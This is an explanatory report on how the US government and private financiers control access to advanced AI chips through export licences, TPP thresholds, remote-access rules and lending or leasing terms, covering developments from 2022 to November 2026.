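# US control over who gets advanced AI chips: export rules, public money and financing terms

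## How an advanced AI chip reaches a customer, and who can refuse or attach conditions

Advanced AI chips are the processors in data centres that companies use to train and run large AI models. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the most widely used ones. Since October 2022 the US government has required an export licence, or official permission for a given shipment, to send the more powerful chips to China, and it later extended the requirement to other countries. A single order can cost tens of billions of dollars, which few companies can pay from their own cash, so banks, leasing companies, government lenders and Nvidia itself also have some say in who gets chips and on what terms.

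The US government could influence who gets advanced AI chips by refusing export licences or by shaping the terms of payment. It can put conditions on subsidies and on export credit (government loans, guarantees or insurance that help foreign buyers pay for American goods), or write rules for the private firms that lease chips or lend against them. How much each measure can do depends on who is involved at each step between the chip's designer and its eventual user.

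### From the designer to the user

Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD design chips that foundries manufacture, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan. AMD's hardware is close behind Nvidia's and sometimes ahead. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that AMD's best data-centre chip of 2025 was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's best at 16-bit arithmetic, a common format in AI work. They still saw no threat to Nvidia's dominance, in large part because so much AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A customer who dislikes Nvidia's terms can therefore turn to AMD, though switching takes time and engineering work. Switching would not avoid a licence requirement, because the same US rules cover both companies' chips.

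TSMC decides how much factory capacity to sell to each chip designer, which limits how many chips are available to sell. Nvidia has responded by committing money far in advance. Its supply and capacity commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter to July 2026, and reached $390 billion by November, according to the filing summary in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia still told investors in its report for the quarter to July 2026 that it faced supply constraints. When there are too few chips, Nvidia decides which customers wait. Competition regulators in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, China and South Korea have asked the company how it allocates supply, among other things.

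The chips then go to companies that build them into servers. Nvidia's direct customers include server makers, distributors and system integrators, as well as some cloud companies and AI developers. Many end users buy from these intermediaries, so Nvidia's published sales figures are a poor guide to where chips end up. Customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for $27.0 billion of its $96.2 billion in revenue that quarter, but Nvidia cautions that the end customer and the shipping address may be somewhere else. A distributor can refuse a suspicious order, but a careless or dishonest distributor can start a diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a buyer, place or use that the rules forbid.

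The servers go into a data centre, whose owner supplies the building and power but may not own the chips. Some operators are very large cloud companies, known as hyperscalers. Others are neoclouds such as CoreWeave, newer firms that mainly rent out AI chips and often rely on borrowed money. The company that uses the computing power may never have bought a chip. Nvidia estimates that one AI research company, which it does not name, contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue only by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. The cloud operator can refuse to serve a user like that, set its terms of use or close its account.

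The US government intervenes in this chain mainly through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. BIS can refuse a licence for a controlled shipment, including one of chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because the regulations also cover certain foreign-made goods that depend on US technology. Since BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the decision can depend on where the buyer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain, has its headquarters. BIS therefore treats a Singapore subsidiary whose ultimate parent is based in Beijing as a Chinese buyer.

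BIS has had less control over remote access, in which customers use chips in a data centre over a network without possessing them. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that export controls do not stop users in a restricted country from renting chips in an unrestricted one, unless those users are under sanctions. The buyer's government can also limit sales that the US has licensed. After the US licensed small numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips for particular customers in China, the Chinese government restricted the purchases, and Nvidia made only a fraction of the shipments its licences allowed.

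### How the rules measure a chip

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS uses a number called total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and the bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. The formula includes a 2 because the industry, by convention, counts each multiply-and-add as two operations. Manufacturers' datasheets already include this doubling, so multiplying the datasheet's operations per second by the bit length gives the same result. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

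There is a trap in the datasheets, though. Manufacturers like to quote the speed that a chip reaches on sparse data, where half the numbers in each small group are zero and the chip can skip them. BIS counts only dense data, with no skipping. For the H100, the Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022, Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a datasheet from Nvidia (2024) explains that figures of this kind halve without sparsity. That leaves about 989 trillion, so

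989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the same at 8 bits as at 16, because it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 2023 rule's main threshold of 4,800. The rule can also cover a less powerful chip, with a TPP of 1,600 or more, if its performance per unit of silicon area is high enough.

Under the Export Administration Regulations, a licence applicant must state the total TPP of each item, so exporters add up the TPP of its chips. A server with eight H100s comes to about 127,000. Anyone with a datasheet can check this figure, but it ignores memory size and bandwidth, which Del Sozzo and colleagues note matter a good deal for AI. Two chips with the same TPP may therefore not be equally useful.

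### Sale, loan, lease, guarantee and rental

A customer who clears export licensing and gets a place in Nvidia's queue still has to pay. The customer can do this in several ways, which differ in who holds legal title, who has the hardware, and who bears the loss if the customer stops paying.

| Arrangement | Who has title | Who has the chips | Who loses if the customer stops paying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
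| Purchase | Customer | Customer | Nobody else, once the seller has the full price |
| Secured loan | Customer, with the chips as the lender's collateral | Customer | Customer's own stake first, then the lender |
| Lease | Lessor | Customer | Lessor and whoever lent to it |
| Guarantee added to a loan or lease | No change | No change | Guarantor, up to the agreed limit |
| Cloud rental | Cloud operator, or its lessor | Cloud operator | Cloud operator, then its own lenders |

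These categories overlap in real contracts. Even a plain sale can include credit. Nvidia has given some customers with strong credit ratings extra time to pay for large orders, and it bears the risk until they pay.

The larger the borrower's own stake in a secured loan, the less the lender can lose if the borrower defaults. The financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*, lists a $2.6 billion loan to CoreWeave that covers 70 percent of the chips' cost. Suppose a borrower on those terms defaults before repaying anything, and the chips resell for only half their purchase price. For every $100 of chips, the borrower loses its $30 and the lender is $20 short. CoreWeave has guaranteed this loan, so the lender could pursue the company for the $20. On a larger, $8.5 billion loan, the lenders rely instead on CoreWeave's contract to supply Meta and,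 with some exceptions, cannot claim on CoreWeave's other assets.

Under a lease, the customer does not own the chips. *AI chip financing*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes a structure in which investors fund a new company that buys the chips from Nvidia and leases them to the user, whose rent repays the investors. The lessor risks the chips losing value faster than the rent comes in. A residual value guarantee covers part of that risk. The guarantor promises the financiers to make up the shortfall if the chips are later worth less than a stated amount, and the customer has no claim on that promise. Pinsent Masons put the amount at 25 percent of the original price in the financing plan that Nvidia announced in August 2026, although Nvidia's filing describes such support as limited and optional. With a 25 percent floor, chips that cost $100 and end up worth $15 would cost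 the guarantor $10.

Leasing also complicates export compliance. When the lessor owns the chips and the customer runs them, it is unclear which of them is responsible for compliance, or how the rules apply if the lessor moves the chips to another customer. Pinsent Masons advise the parties to settle this in the contract. They also warn that leasing does not increase the supply of chips, so a customer with a lessor's financing must still wait for an allocation.

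A guarantee can also carry conditions. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee part of the lease and power payments for a data-centre campus in Ohio that OpenAI will occupy, up to a limit of $105 billion. In exchange, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026), OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment there, even though the guarantee doesn't cover the purchase of chips. This is a clear example of a financing term shaping access, but it determines only which supplier OpenAI uses on one campus, not whether OpenAI or anyone else may have advanced chips.

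### Forbidding, pricing and withdrawing access

These arrangements involve three different powers, and much of the disagreement about financing as a tool of control comes from running them together.

BIS can forbid an export, which means the customer cannot have the chips at any price. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would now need a licence to export the H20, a chip it sold in China. As a result, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. Private firms can refuse a customer too, but a customer refused by one bank or lessor can try another. A refusal by Nvidia would hurt much more because of its market share, though the customer could still try AMD or resellers.

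Pricing access means offering terms that only some customers can meet, such as interest rates, deposits and demands for a guarantor. Cape Fear Advisors report rates from 7 to 15 percent on CoreWeave's loans, with 7 percent on the loan backed by Meta's contract, and conclude that lenders price this debt according to which company stands behind the equipment. On $1 billion of debt, the difference between those rates is $80 million in the first year. Doubts about the hardware add to this effect, since banks and investors value the chips less as collateral than Nvidia does, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026). At some point, these terms lead a weaker borrower to buy fewer chips or none.

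Financing terms can influence only customers who need the money. Nvidia describes neoclouds and AI developers as short of investment-grade credit, and expects the large cloud companies, or hyperscalers, to keep securing sites and power without its help. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, of which hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56 percent, according to the breakdown at secwatch.observer. The other 44 percent is a rough estimate of the share that financing terms could affect, and probably too high, because it includes established businesses with money of their own. A foreign buyer backed by a rich government would be equally hard to influence through loan terms.

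After delivery, a cloud operator can withdraw access most easily, since it already has the chips and need only cut off the user. A lender or lessor has to get the hardware back, and usually needs grounds under the contract, such as a missed payment or a broken covenant, which is a promise in a loan or lease whose breach lets the other side demand repayment or take the asset back. In principle, a covenant could cover where the chips are or who uses them. *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* (Morales, 2026) describes a five-year "hell-or-high-water" lease under which SpaceX makes quarterly payments for chips that another company buys, and must keep paying whatever happens to the equipment. The creditors worry that SpaceX might put the chips in orbit, where no one could repossess them. Chips in a data centre in an uncooperative country present a more ordinary version of the same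 problem.

A lender repossesses machines to recover money. If a customer pays on time but lets a forbidden user onto them, the lender has little commercial reason to step in unless the contract or the law gives it one.

The evidence on all this is scattered across legal texts, economic arguments, the terms of particular licences, public programme documents, company filings and contracts, enforcement tests, court records and estimates of where chips went. Nobody has run a controlled experiment, such as randomly offering similar customers a sale, a lease or a cloud account and then checking who ended up using the chips. Simple comparisons can mislead because firms that lease often could not easily buy, and because supply and prices were changing in the same years as the export rules. Court records are also biased, since they cover only the schemes that investigators found.

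## What US export rules allow and forbid, from 2022 to November 2026

BIS has rewritten its rules on advanced AI chips nearly every year since 2022, each time changing the grounds for refusing an export licence. At first, the decision depended mainly on the chip and the destination country. By November 2026, BIS could also refuse a licence because of who owned the buyer, how many of the same chips the seller had shipped to Americans, or who would use the chips remotely.

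BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the executive branch control the movement of goods, software and technology for national security and foreign policy reasons. The controls apply to exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, where an item stays in the same foreign country but its user or use changes. The Act also exempts BIS from the public notice and comment that most federal agencies must go through before a rule takes effect. BIS relied on that exemption in November 2026, as Johnson reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

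These rules are hard to apply to computing sold as a service, because the customer never receives an item. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under that opinion, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could still rent one in Malaysia.

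### Chips, countries and owners: 2022 to 2025

BIS's first broad controls on AI chips, issued on October 7, 2022, stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, as the think tank CSIS explained in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure of processing power that BIS now calls TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a link of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but needed no licence because its link ran at 400 gigabytes per second.

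CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds two mistakes in this design. BIS relied too heavily on link speed, which manufacturers could understate or leave "configurable" and raise after the sale. It also underestimated how far a developer could get by connecting large numbers of weaker chips, which is inefficient but works. The second problem is harder to fix because a limit on what a single chip can do doesn't restrict how many chips a buyer can have.

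In October 2023, BIS stopped using link speed, or interconnect bandwidth, as a test and relied on TPP together with performance per unit of silicon area, according to the consultancy Access Partnership's *Access Alert*. The A800 then needed a licence, as the A100 already did. BIS kept the previous year's China-wide licensing and added more countries, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The additions came from lists that BIS calls country groups. Group D:5 holds the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. Groups D:1 and D:4 hold countries that raise other security or missile concerns, including Vietnam and Saudi Arabia. The rule also made licensing depend on where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

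In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the Data Center Validated End User programme, which let operators that met certain prerequisites receive chips and other data-centre equipment without a separate licence for each delivery. The programme was an early case of BIS offering easier access in exchange for conditions, though the conditions concerned security rather than how the operator paid.

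The Biden administration went much further in its last week. In *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published on January 15, 2025 and usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the whole world and then relaxed it by country. There were three tiers:

- The United States and 18 close allies could get chips almost freely.
- Most other countries had national limits. The general allowance was 790 million TPP per country from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, and vetted data-centre operators could go beyond it.
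- The arms-embargoed countries and Macau faced a presumption of denial, which means that BIS refuses unless the applicant gives it a strong reason not to.

BIS also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed AI models for the first time. According to a summary by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the aim was to let countries and companies obtain large clusters of chips if they accepted certain safety and security measures. National limits addressed the objection about large numbers of weaker chips because they applied to total computing power, not the power of each chip.

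Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Days before the deadline, the Trump administration, facing objections from industry and allied governments, announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months, and in the meantime the old text remained in the regulations. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes continuing doubt about which parts still applied, because some had restated earlier BIS guidance.

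### The January 2026 rule for China

While that doubt lasted, BIS loosened the rules for China, their main target. President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government. BIS carried this out on January 15, 2026 in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still need a licence for every such sale, but BIS now reviews applications case by case instead of with a presumption of denial.

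Two technical limits decide which chips qualify. The law firm Pillsbury gives them as a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the processor and its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS evidently fitted the limits to the two chips the president had named. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so its TPP is also about 15,800, and its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, so

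1,307 × 16 ≈ 20,900

which is less than 1 percent under the limit. Its bandwidth is 6,000. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000 and fails both tests. The bandwidth limit makes up for a weakness of TPP, which takes no account of memory. It prevents a designer from keeping the arithmetic under 21,000 and adding much faster memory, which would help a good deal in running AI models.

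The rule also includes a new kind of condition about supply. The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay orders from customers in the United States, allowing for normal lead times. It must also certify that the sales will not take foundry capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for American users. Under the Federal Register text, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may be "no more than 50%" of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.

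BIS applies the cap to each product separately, so half the units of a chip is also half its computing power. If AMD had shipped 100,000 MI325Xs to American users, it could send up to 50,000 to China. A company could not use American sales of Blackwell chips to justify sending more H200s to China. A chip designed only for the Chinese market, as Nvidia's H20 was, would have an allowance of zero because it would have no American sales.

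The foundry condition is harder to apply. When chips are scarce, almost any factory capacity used for China could have made something for an American buyer, so the condition could rule out most sales or none, depending on how strictly BIS reads it. BIS also relies heavily on what exporters tell it, because they know their own orders far better than any official does.

The sale must also comply with separate bans on military and certain other uses and users. The Chinese company receiving the chips must run strict checks on its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips. Every shipment must be tested in the United States before export.

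In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, published a month after the rule, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that these conditions are hard to audit and enforce, and that the sales add to China's stock of high-end chips and so help it build better AI models. The cap and the testing are easier to verify because they happen before the chips leave. The customer checks are weaker because they take place inside China and the company that wants the business carries them out.

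On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It said that the ultimate-parent test applies wherever the recipient is, so a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary cannot take delivery of the chips without a licence. BIS restated this in November as existing law. Under the view of cloud computing that BIS had held since 2009, however, the subsidiary could still rent the same chips in someone else's data centre.

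### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS closed much of that gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule. It took effect on November 19, 2026, before public comment, which BIS is accepting until January 19, 2027. The rule controls the hardware and makes the licence depend on what the data centre will do with it. BIS still does not class renting a chip as an export, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, describes the rule as doing so. Wiley's lawyers read the rule as narrowing the old position on cloud computing without fully reversing it.

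The central provision is a new section of the regulations, 744.24. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to any overseas data centre that it knows will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. An exporter counts as knowing this if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, so it cannot protect itself by declining to ask. BIS expects exporters and data centres to look into their customers' direct and indirect owners.

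"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. With the H100's TPP of about 15,800, worked out earlier from its datasheet, the threshold comes to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 H100s

or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. With B200s it takes only about 333 chips. For comparison, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, chips that match the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. That cluster would exceed the threshold by a factor of 2.7. So the limit leaves room for ordinary business use and a fair amount of research, but would catch a cluster of the size that produced a leading Chinese model two years earlier.

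TPP measures speed, though, not the amount of work done. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year gets about 24 times as much computing as one that rents 1,500 for a week, but only the week-long rental is over the threshold. Whether a rental is over the threshold may also depend on whether BIS counts customers separately or together. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in the same building, neither reaches the threshold alone, but together they pass it. BIS refers to "companies" in its summary of the rule and to "an entity" in its explanation. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up customers among the key points on which industry should comment.

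An operator cannot get under the limit by spreading a customer's chips across linked data centres, because BIS counts them together. Data centres are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. A customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators, for a total of 2,100. These would be useful for running models or many small experiments, but much less useful for training one large model, which needs fast connections between all the chips.

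If an operator with lawfully exported chips later begins to supply a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer. Whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, then needs a licence, even if they took no part in the original sale. A lessor or lender that repossesses chips and places them with a new operator therefore has reason to check who that operator's customers are. Building the chips into foreign-made equipment does not avoid the licence requirement, because this section does not allow the usual exception for foreign products in which US parts make up a small enough share.

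One exception is commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see, because BIS does not consider them the same kind of threat. But the operator has to know what its customer is running, and the chips that rank videos can also train a language model.

BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case. If a data centre in Japan applied to rent a Chinese company time on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, BIS would, on paper, weigh the application on its merits. But it would presume denial if Nvidia applied to ship the same chips to the company in China, because the January rule relaxed the review only of weaker chips.

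Data centres that were already supplying Chinese customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". That phrase covers future chip deliveries to the operator and does not mention fines for past conduct. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS also makes several "significant but contestable" assertions about whether past arrangements like these were legal. Even if a court rejected those assertions, BIS could still refuse to license new chips for the operator, which matters to operators that plan to buy the next generation.

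### Five new countries and the end of the Diffusion Rule

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower standing in the export control system.

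Companies with a US headquarters, or a US ultimate parent, are exempt from this country requirement if the exporter files certain reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one and wait. The exemption depends on who receives or uses the chips, so the Malaysian firm would still seem to need a licence for machines it runs, even if an American bank or leasing company holds title to them. The exemption also does not extend to section 744.24, so the chips need a licence if the American company rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese AI developer.

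In the same document BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement and its control on model weights. It restored the earlier licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, the basis of its authority over chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

BIS also tightened the rules for foundries. A foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise, and BIS has allowed fewer ways to show this when the designer comes from a country to which AI chip exports need a licence. Without these rules, a company that could neither buy nor rent Nvidia's chips might have designed its own and had TSMC make them.

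The following cases show how the parts fit together for a new order of H100s.

| Who receives the chips, and for what | Licence needed? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Chinese company in Shenzhen | Yes | Country |
| A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company | Yes | Country and ultimate parent |
| A Saudi cloud company in Riyadh | Yes | Country group D:4 |
| A Malaysian cloud company in Malaysia | Yes | One of the five new countries |
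| A US cloud company in Malaysia, for local customers | No | US headquarters, if the exporter reports the sale |
| A French cloud company in France, renting 1,000 to a Chinese AI developer | Yes | Use, above 12,000,000 TPP |
| The same French company, renting the developer 500 | No | Below the threshold |
| The same French company, renting 1,000 to a Chinese online shop for recommendations | No | Recommender exception |

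The table does not include how the recipient pays. The answer for the French company is the same whether it buys its chips outright, borrows the money or leases them.

### Two bills in Congress

A later administration could undo all of these rules as quickly as BIS issued them, and members of Congress have tried to write parts of them into statute. The Remote Access Security Act would extend the Export Control Reform Act to remote access itself. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, it also needs Senate approval and the president's signature. The Senate version, S. 3519, has sponsors from both parties, including Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Ron Wyden.

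The bill would still matter now that BIS has acted, because Section 744.24 applies only to chips in overseas data centres, which have been exported. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia appears to fall outside that section. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the bill as covering certain foreign access to computing power hosted in the United States, and expects it to introduce customer checks like those banks carry out.

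The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law that December. The supply certificates in the January 2026 rule partly serve the same purpose for sales to China. They are weaker in one respect, because BIS can waive or rewrite them, whereas only Congress could have changed the Act.

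### The written rule and the actual decision

Legal texts can establish who may be refused chips, but they are much weaker evidence of who is actually refused. The clearest example is the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that was still in the regulations in the summer of 2025, although BIS had publicly said it would not enforce it. BIS also drafts rules that never take effect, including one it withdrew in March 2026.

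Companies have also needed licences that no published threshold required. Nvidia's H20 performs about 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 2,400, half the main 2023 threshold. Nvidia designed the chip to need no licence for China, and it needed none until April 2025, when the government told the company that one was required.

Case-by-case review leaves the decision to officials, who can approve nearly every application or hardly any. An application left unanswered for a year has the same effect as a refusal but isn't recorded as one. BIS treats information about individual applications as confidential, so outsiders mostly learn of decisions from company filings and press reports. Even approved sales may not go through, as when China's own government held back purchases of the H200. Evidence beyond the rules themselves is needed to determine how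 often BIS refuses applications and how much its power to refuse moves chips from one buyer to another.

### Objections to the November rule

The choice of countries drew criticism at once. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS gave no country-by-country account of its evidence. BIS also did not estimate how much diversion the new licences would stop that better enforcement of the old rules would not. Singapore's government replied that the country is a trusted business hub and that it does not condone companies using their links to Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). The rule looks partly like a response to one case, because it came days after press reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation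 over Nvidia chips that allegedly reached China.

A defender could answer that evidence of smuggling is often part of a live investigation and cannot be published. The reactions in the region also suggest that the designation has had some effect, or at least that governments want to be seen to act. Ang reports that Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country does not want to be a transshipment hub and will look more closely at data centres. Malaysia had begun checking whether imported chips had been re-exported, though it announced this three days before the rule. A better argument against the list of five countries is that smugglers can move to a sixth, which BIS can add only after it notices the move.

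The industry's complaint is the cost of compliance. An operator now has to trace its customers' owners, add up their use across linked sites and know roughly what they are running. By early December, according to AIAIAI.FYI, the research firm SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. That is a large sum for a little over two weeks, but it doesn't measure harm, because delayed business may go ahead once the licences arrive, and some of the cancelled contracts were presumably rentals to Chinese developers, which BIS set out to stop. The burden is also uneven. The American exemption spares the biggest cloud companies much of the paperwork in the five countries, and the recommender exception helps anyone whose Chinese customers are shops and video apps. Smaller local operators get less relief, but they can ask for changes during the comment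 period. Ang reports that the Asia-Pacific head of Digital Realty, an American data-centre company, pointed out at a roundtable in Singapore on November 17 that the rule is still interim.

The doubts about BIS's capacity seem the most serious. Bureaucracy Times asks how the government would know whether the new approach helps it track chips. Reuters' report in The Straits Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), describes the Commerce Department as rushing to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, an unusual thing for an agency to announce. Remote access is also harder to inspect than a shipment. An inspector can count the servers in a hall but needs the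 operator's records to learn who is logged in to them, and the operator can reassign the servers in minutes.

BIS has tried to compensate for its small size by making exporters and data centres do the checking. The penalty for doing it badly is losing access to future chips. That should work on a large operator that buys every new generation and has a reputation to protect, but it will do little to deter a company set up for a single purchase, because that company doesn't plan to buy again. Supporters of the Chip Security Act, a separate bill, want chips to report their own location, but this would not reveal who is renting them.

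## The argument that renting or lending keeps more control than selling

BIS began requiring licences for large overseas rentals in November 2026 because it saw them as a way around its controls. Fifteen months earlier, two American think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had published *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), recommending renting as a better form of control than selling. The paper responded to a deal under which Nvidia would give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. RAND argued that the deal gave up leverage, and that the US could get similar benefits by selling Chinese customers remote access and keeping the chips.

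American cloud companies would buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers over a network. The US would earn money from both Nvidia's sale of the chips and the rent. RAND argues that renting would also give the US more control than selling, for three reasons. Sold chips are "gone forever". A rental can end at any stage, and each renewal is a chance to renegotiate. A cloud company can also see how its customers use the chips, so it can look for links to the Chinese military. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) adds that a provider could detect and stop a prohibited activity, such as a very large training run.

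### How well the premises hold

Sales are hard to reverse. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (September 2025) compares a chip to a generator, whose manufacturer has no say in what the owner powers with it. But a leading AI developer needs new chips regularly, and the US can refuse to sell the next batch. RAND puts the replacement cycle at three to four years and assumes that cloud contracts come up for renewal more often. However, Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. Those contracts come up for renewal less often than a developer replaces its chips.

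A cloud operator can technically cut off a customer in minutes, but the US government may not have the power to make it do so. Tan explains that BIS could have attached conditions on remote use to its licences for chips sent abroad, but it had not done so by May 2026. BIS has even less power to order a shutdown at data centres inside the US, which the government could most easily police, because selling chips to a company that operates there is not an export.

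The November 2026 rule was the first real test of this argument. AIAIAI.FYI reported $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled cloud business, which suggests that operators drop or postpone Chinese rentals when their future chip supply is at stake. However, Rogelberg (2026) reports in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* that SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind that figure, expects large Chinese cloud companies to double their leasing of overseas data centres between 2026 and 2029.

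US data centres, which the rule does not cover, provide about 13 percent of China's remote access to American AI chips, according to an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that Rogelberg cites. Most of that share goes to ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, which the center expects to be renting the equivalent of 60,000 Blackwell chips in the US by the end of 2026. That figure is very rough, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000, and some of the chips may serve TikTok's American business rather than Chinese AI research. Tan had predicted that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the US. If they do, the result will closely resemble RAND's proposal, but without an export rule.

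The second stream of revenue that RAND saw as an advantage of renting also gives American cloud companies a reason to oppose cutting off renters. Tan adds that the US can cut off access only once, and that China can retaliate. China restricted rare earth exports in 2025 after the US extended export controls to majority-owned Chinese subsidiaries.

According to Tan, cloud providers have the technical means to monitor their customers' work but generally say that they don't, partly to protect privacy. A customer can also hide behind a shell company or split a training run among several clusters. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes a bill that would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Josh Gottheimer, one of its sponsors, said it would give cloud companies legal clarity, which suggests that some are unsure whether they may report.

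The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also lets US intelligence agencies collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in third countries for this reason, which would leave the US with the least information about the customers most worth monitoring.

### What the customer keeps

Ending a rental does not undo the work a customer has already done on the chips. A customer that trains a model on rented chips keeps the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and can copy them to its own machines before anyone closes its account. Training a model takes weeks or months, so a customer could train many models during a five-year contract.

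Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest large language models. Tan also reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had remote access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, which Tan considers enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. That may be an underestimate, since the chips' combined speed is roughly two and a half times that of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3. Tencent's $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider covered 15,000 B200s, 45 times the threshold in the November rule.

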